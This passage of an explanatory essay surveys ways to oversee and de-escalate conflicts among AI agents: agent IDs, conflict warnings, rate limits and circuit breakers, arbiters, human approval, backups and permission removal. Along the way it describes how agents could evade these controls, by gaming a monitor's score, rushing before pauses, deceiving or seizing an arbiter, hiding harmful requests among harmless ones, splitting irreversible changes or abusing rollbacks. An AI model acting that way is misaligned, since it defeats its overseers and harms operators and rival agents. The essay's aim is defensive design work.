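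An arbiter also needs to know which agent sent each command. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running agent an ID, which could link the agent to a responsible person or company and to any sub-agents it creates. The paper also proposes systems for agents to report incidents, because the company running one agent often can't see what it does to another. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, could make companies less reluctant to take part.

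Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal IDs or use them to pick targets, and that false reports could distract investigators from real incidents. If one report is enough to suspend an agent, each side in a conflict between agents has a reason to report the other first. IDs also don't determine who has to pay for damage. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents.

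### Warnings at the first clash

When a conversation becomes tense, the mildest intervention is to tell the participants. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) tested this on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum, with a browser extension called ConvoWizard. When a user starts a reply, ConvoWizard uses the forecasting program CRAFT to estimate the risk that the conversation will turn hostile, and shows a warning if the estimate is above 0.55. As the user types, it updates the estimate every five seconds and shows whether the draft raises or lowers the risk.

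Forty-seven people used ConvoWizard for a month and answered a survey. Fourteen of them then finished a two-month randomised trial, in which it was switched on for a random half of the posts they replied to. The researchers compared 334 pairs of replies, matched by author and by the risk before the reply. These are the results for tense conversations:

| | ConvoWizard off | ConvoWizard on |
|---|---|---|
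| Average time spent on a reply | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Share of sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Share of replies in a formal style | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Correlation between drafting time and risk | 0.05 | −0.06 |

Drafts tended to become slightly riskier as people wrote them without ConvoWizard, and slightly less risky with it. People also spent about 9% longer on their replies in tense conversations when ConvoWizard was on. The extra time may not be a response to the warnings, since people spent about 7% longer in calm conversations too, although that increase was not statistically significant. The effects are small, and the trial didn't measure whether conversations stayed civil.

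Participants could see the risk estimate, so they may have lowered it without making their replies friendlier. One participant kept rewording a reply until the warning colour went away, which may only have removed words that CRAFT associates with hostility. An AI agent that can see a monitor's score could learn to do the same, so Reid and colleagues advise developers not to use such scores to reward agents.

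A hostile user could also use ConvoWizard to make a comment more provocative, so Chang and colleagues admitted only people with an established history on the forum. A single false alarm does little harm, but people who see them often may stop reading the warnings. One participant complained that everything seemed to be in danger of tension.

Moderators can intervene with more authority than participants. For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators and showed them a prototype that ranks live discussions by CRAFT's estimate of risk. The administrators can't punish anyone before an offence, so until then they intervene informally, by joining the discussion, posting a neutral comment or reminding people of the rules.

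These interventions can backfire. One administrator found them ineffective because editors assume that an administrator who appears is preparing to punish someone. An operator's message might have a similar effect on AI agents if each tries to secure its position before the operator acts.

The prototype's risk estimates mostly matched the administrators' own judgement, and five of the nine said the tool would help them find conversations at risk. One said about 60 ongoing discussions were at risk at any time, too many for one person to follow. The study shows that a tool like this could save administrators time, but Schluger and colleagues measured no outcomes, so it does not show that the tool prevents attacks.

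The administrators also described editors who follow every rule while wearing others down until somebody loses their temper. A moderator who blames the first person to become openly hostile would reward this tactic. AI agents could use it too, by provoking a rival through acts that each look harmless.

### Pauses and rate limits during the spiral

When agents retaliate quickly, a person may have no time to intervene unless something slows the agents down. If hostility grows by half each round and a round takes ten seconds, it grows tenfold in about 57 seconds (ln 10 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7 rounds). With a rate limit of one round every ten minutes, the same growth takes about 57 minutes.

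The rate limit delays the escalation, but the loop gain stays at 1.5 unless the agents' rules change, for example so that they forgive some provocations. The limit could also make the escalation worse if agents make each permitted act more severe.

Stock exchanges have long used automatic pauses called circuit breakers. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index during the day normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Some exchanges also use price limits, which let trading continue only within a set range of prices.

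The best-known objection to both is the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which drives the price towards the limit. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how this could happen.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two days that week, trading resumed after the first halt and reached the second threshold within minutes. Regulators then suspended the rule. But investors had other reasons to sell, and the two thresholds were very close together. In March 2020, the US market reached its first threshold of 7% on four days but never reached its second, at 13%.

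Studies of individual shares also disagree. In 2003, Cho and colleagues found that prices in Taiwan accelerated as they approached their upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. In 2007, Abad and Pascual found no such magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching the limit starts a short auction. Traders there can soon trade again, so they have less reason to rush. This suggests that short, predictable pauses are less likely to cause a rush than a long shutdown, although the two markets differ in other ways.

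Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, simulated the same market with price limits and with circuit breakers. The two worked about equally well with the same settings, but price limits did worse when their time range was shorter than the time before unfilled orders were cancelled. Mizuta and Yagi caution that this advantage for circuit breakers applies only to individual shares whose prices fall because of mistaken orders.

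AI agents could deepen market crashes even if none of them is hostile. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened a simulated crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of AI agents. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking over an unusual share of resources. The response would begin with higher transaction costs or rate limits for the fastest agents and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. Full activity would resume once the problem had been identified and, if necessary, contained.

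This is a proposal, and its triggers could cause many false alarms because a count of transactions, like VPIN, rises even when agents are simply busy. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, which would at least let a service pause the agents without shutting people out.

A magnet effect is plausible among AI agents, since an agent that expects a pause has a reason to act before it. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in Payne's games with deadlines than in those without. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't plan around them. But agents may blame a rival for an unexpected pause, so the operator should tell all of them who imposed it and why.

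A pause can also benefit the agent that acted last. If one agent overwrites a file just before the pause, its version stays in place until the pause ends. The operator could remove this advantage by restoring the last undisputed version as soon as the pause begins. The pause also has to cover every agent involved, whereas during the Flash Crash individual shares were paused separately.

### Policing by a third party

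Some monkeys break up fights without taking sides, a behavior researchers call policing. In 2006 Jessica Flack and colleagues reported an experiment on captive pigtailed macaques in which they temporarily removed the few powerful animals that policed fights. According to *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, the group Flack observed had 84 members, 48 of them socially mature.

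*Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* recounts that biting became more frequent and aggression more intense without the policing animals. Flack and colleagues also found that the remaining monkeys groomed, played and sat with fewer and less varied partners. The effect was large compared with how rarely the powerful animals stepped in, so counting interventions would have greatly understated these animals' value, probably because the prospect of an intervention already discourages fights.

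The researchers deliberately removed the powerful animals, which gives stronger evidence than watching which fights those animals happened to stop. But the removal also took away everything else they did in the group. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* adds that policing may work only in societies where a few individuals hold much more power than the rest.

For AI agents, the equivalent would be an arbiter that can stop any of them but that none of them can stop. That would make the arbiter a valuable target, because an agent that deceived or took control of it could use it against rivals. The arbiter would also have to notice a fight and intervene before the damage is done.

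### Approval and backups near the point of no return

When an action can't be undone, the safest approach is to hold it until someone has approved it. Chan and colleagues call this kind of safeguard an oversight layer. It needs no advance warning, because the action waits, but the reviewer needs enough time to think. A person who spends three minutes on each request can review 160 in an eight-hour day, while a group of agents could send that many within minutes.

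Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest adding known bad requests to the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. They report no trials of these measures on agents in conflict.

An agent could get around human approval by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones, or by splitting an irreversible change into steps that each look reversible. The approval also has to come from the right person. The researcher who twice approved the reset of Ash's email in *Agents of Chaos* was not Ash's owner. The system should treat an unanswered request as refused, because otherwise an agent could go ahead without approval just by waiting.

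Approval requirements can also give one agent an advantage in a conflict. If overwriting a rival's file needs no approval but restoring it does, the agent doing the damage can act faster than the one repairing it. The requirements should therefore be at least as strict for overwriting as for restoring.

Restorable backups make more actions reversible. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 system that can undo a language model's actions by restoring an earlier saved state. But the backups have to go back to before the conflict started. If an operator keeps seven days of backups and discovers a fight that began nine days ago, every copy may contain some of the damage. The operator also needs to prevent the agents from deleting or altering the copies.

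Restoring a backup after a false alarm erases the legitimate work done since the backup was made. In a real conflict, restoring the files could set the agents off again, because each would find its work undone and might blame a rival. A safer order is to pause the agents, correct the conflicting instructions, restore the files and then let the agents continue.

An agent could request a rollback to undo a rival's legitimate work. Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent third party could decide when to reverse a transaction. They also warn that easy rollbacks give people less reason to monitor their agents, though an insurance charge might counteract this. Restoring a backup cannot reverse harms such as a leaked secret or a physical injury.

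### Removing permissions from every side

If agents keep trying to lock one another out, the operator can take away the permissions that let them do it. If the operator removes these from every agent at once, it doesn't have to decide who started the conflict. If only one agent loses them, its rival can still lock it out. Agents might also learn to provoke or accuse their rivals so that the operator takes away the rivals' permissions.

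The change has to reach every agent before the next irreversible act. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that was allowed to spend $20,000. Its owner lowered the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation, but the agent had checked the limit only at the start and agreed to a price above the new one. For the same reason, an agent and its sub-agents could keep deleting files after the agent had lost permission to do so. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking permissions before every sensitive action and ensuring that shutting down an agent also shuts down its sub-agents.

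Equal treatment can still be exploited. An agent that is about to lose could provoke the operator into disarming everyone, which would deny its rival the win. Agents that know they are about to be disarmed also have a reason to rush to act first, as traders do when they expect a trading halt. The operator should therefore disarm them in one step and without notice, using an account that none of the agents can cancel.

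An interruption could remove only the agents' power to delete data, stop other agents' programs or cancel accounts. They could still read files and exchange messages, which they would need to do to reach a truce. Anthropic's shared-machine experiment would be a good way to test this. Researchers could remove those powers from all three agents at the first sign of sabotage in a random half of the runs, then compare how many runs in each half end in a truce.
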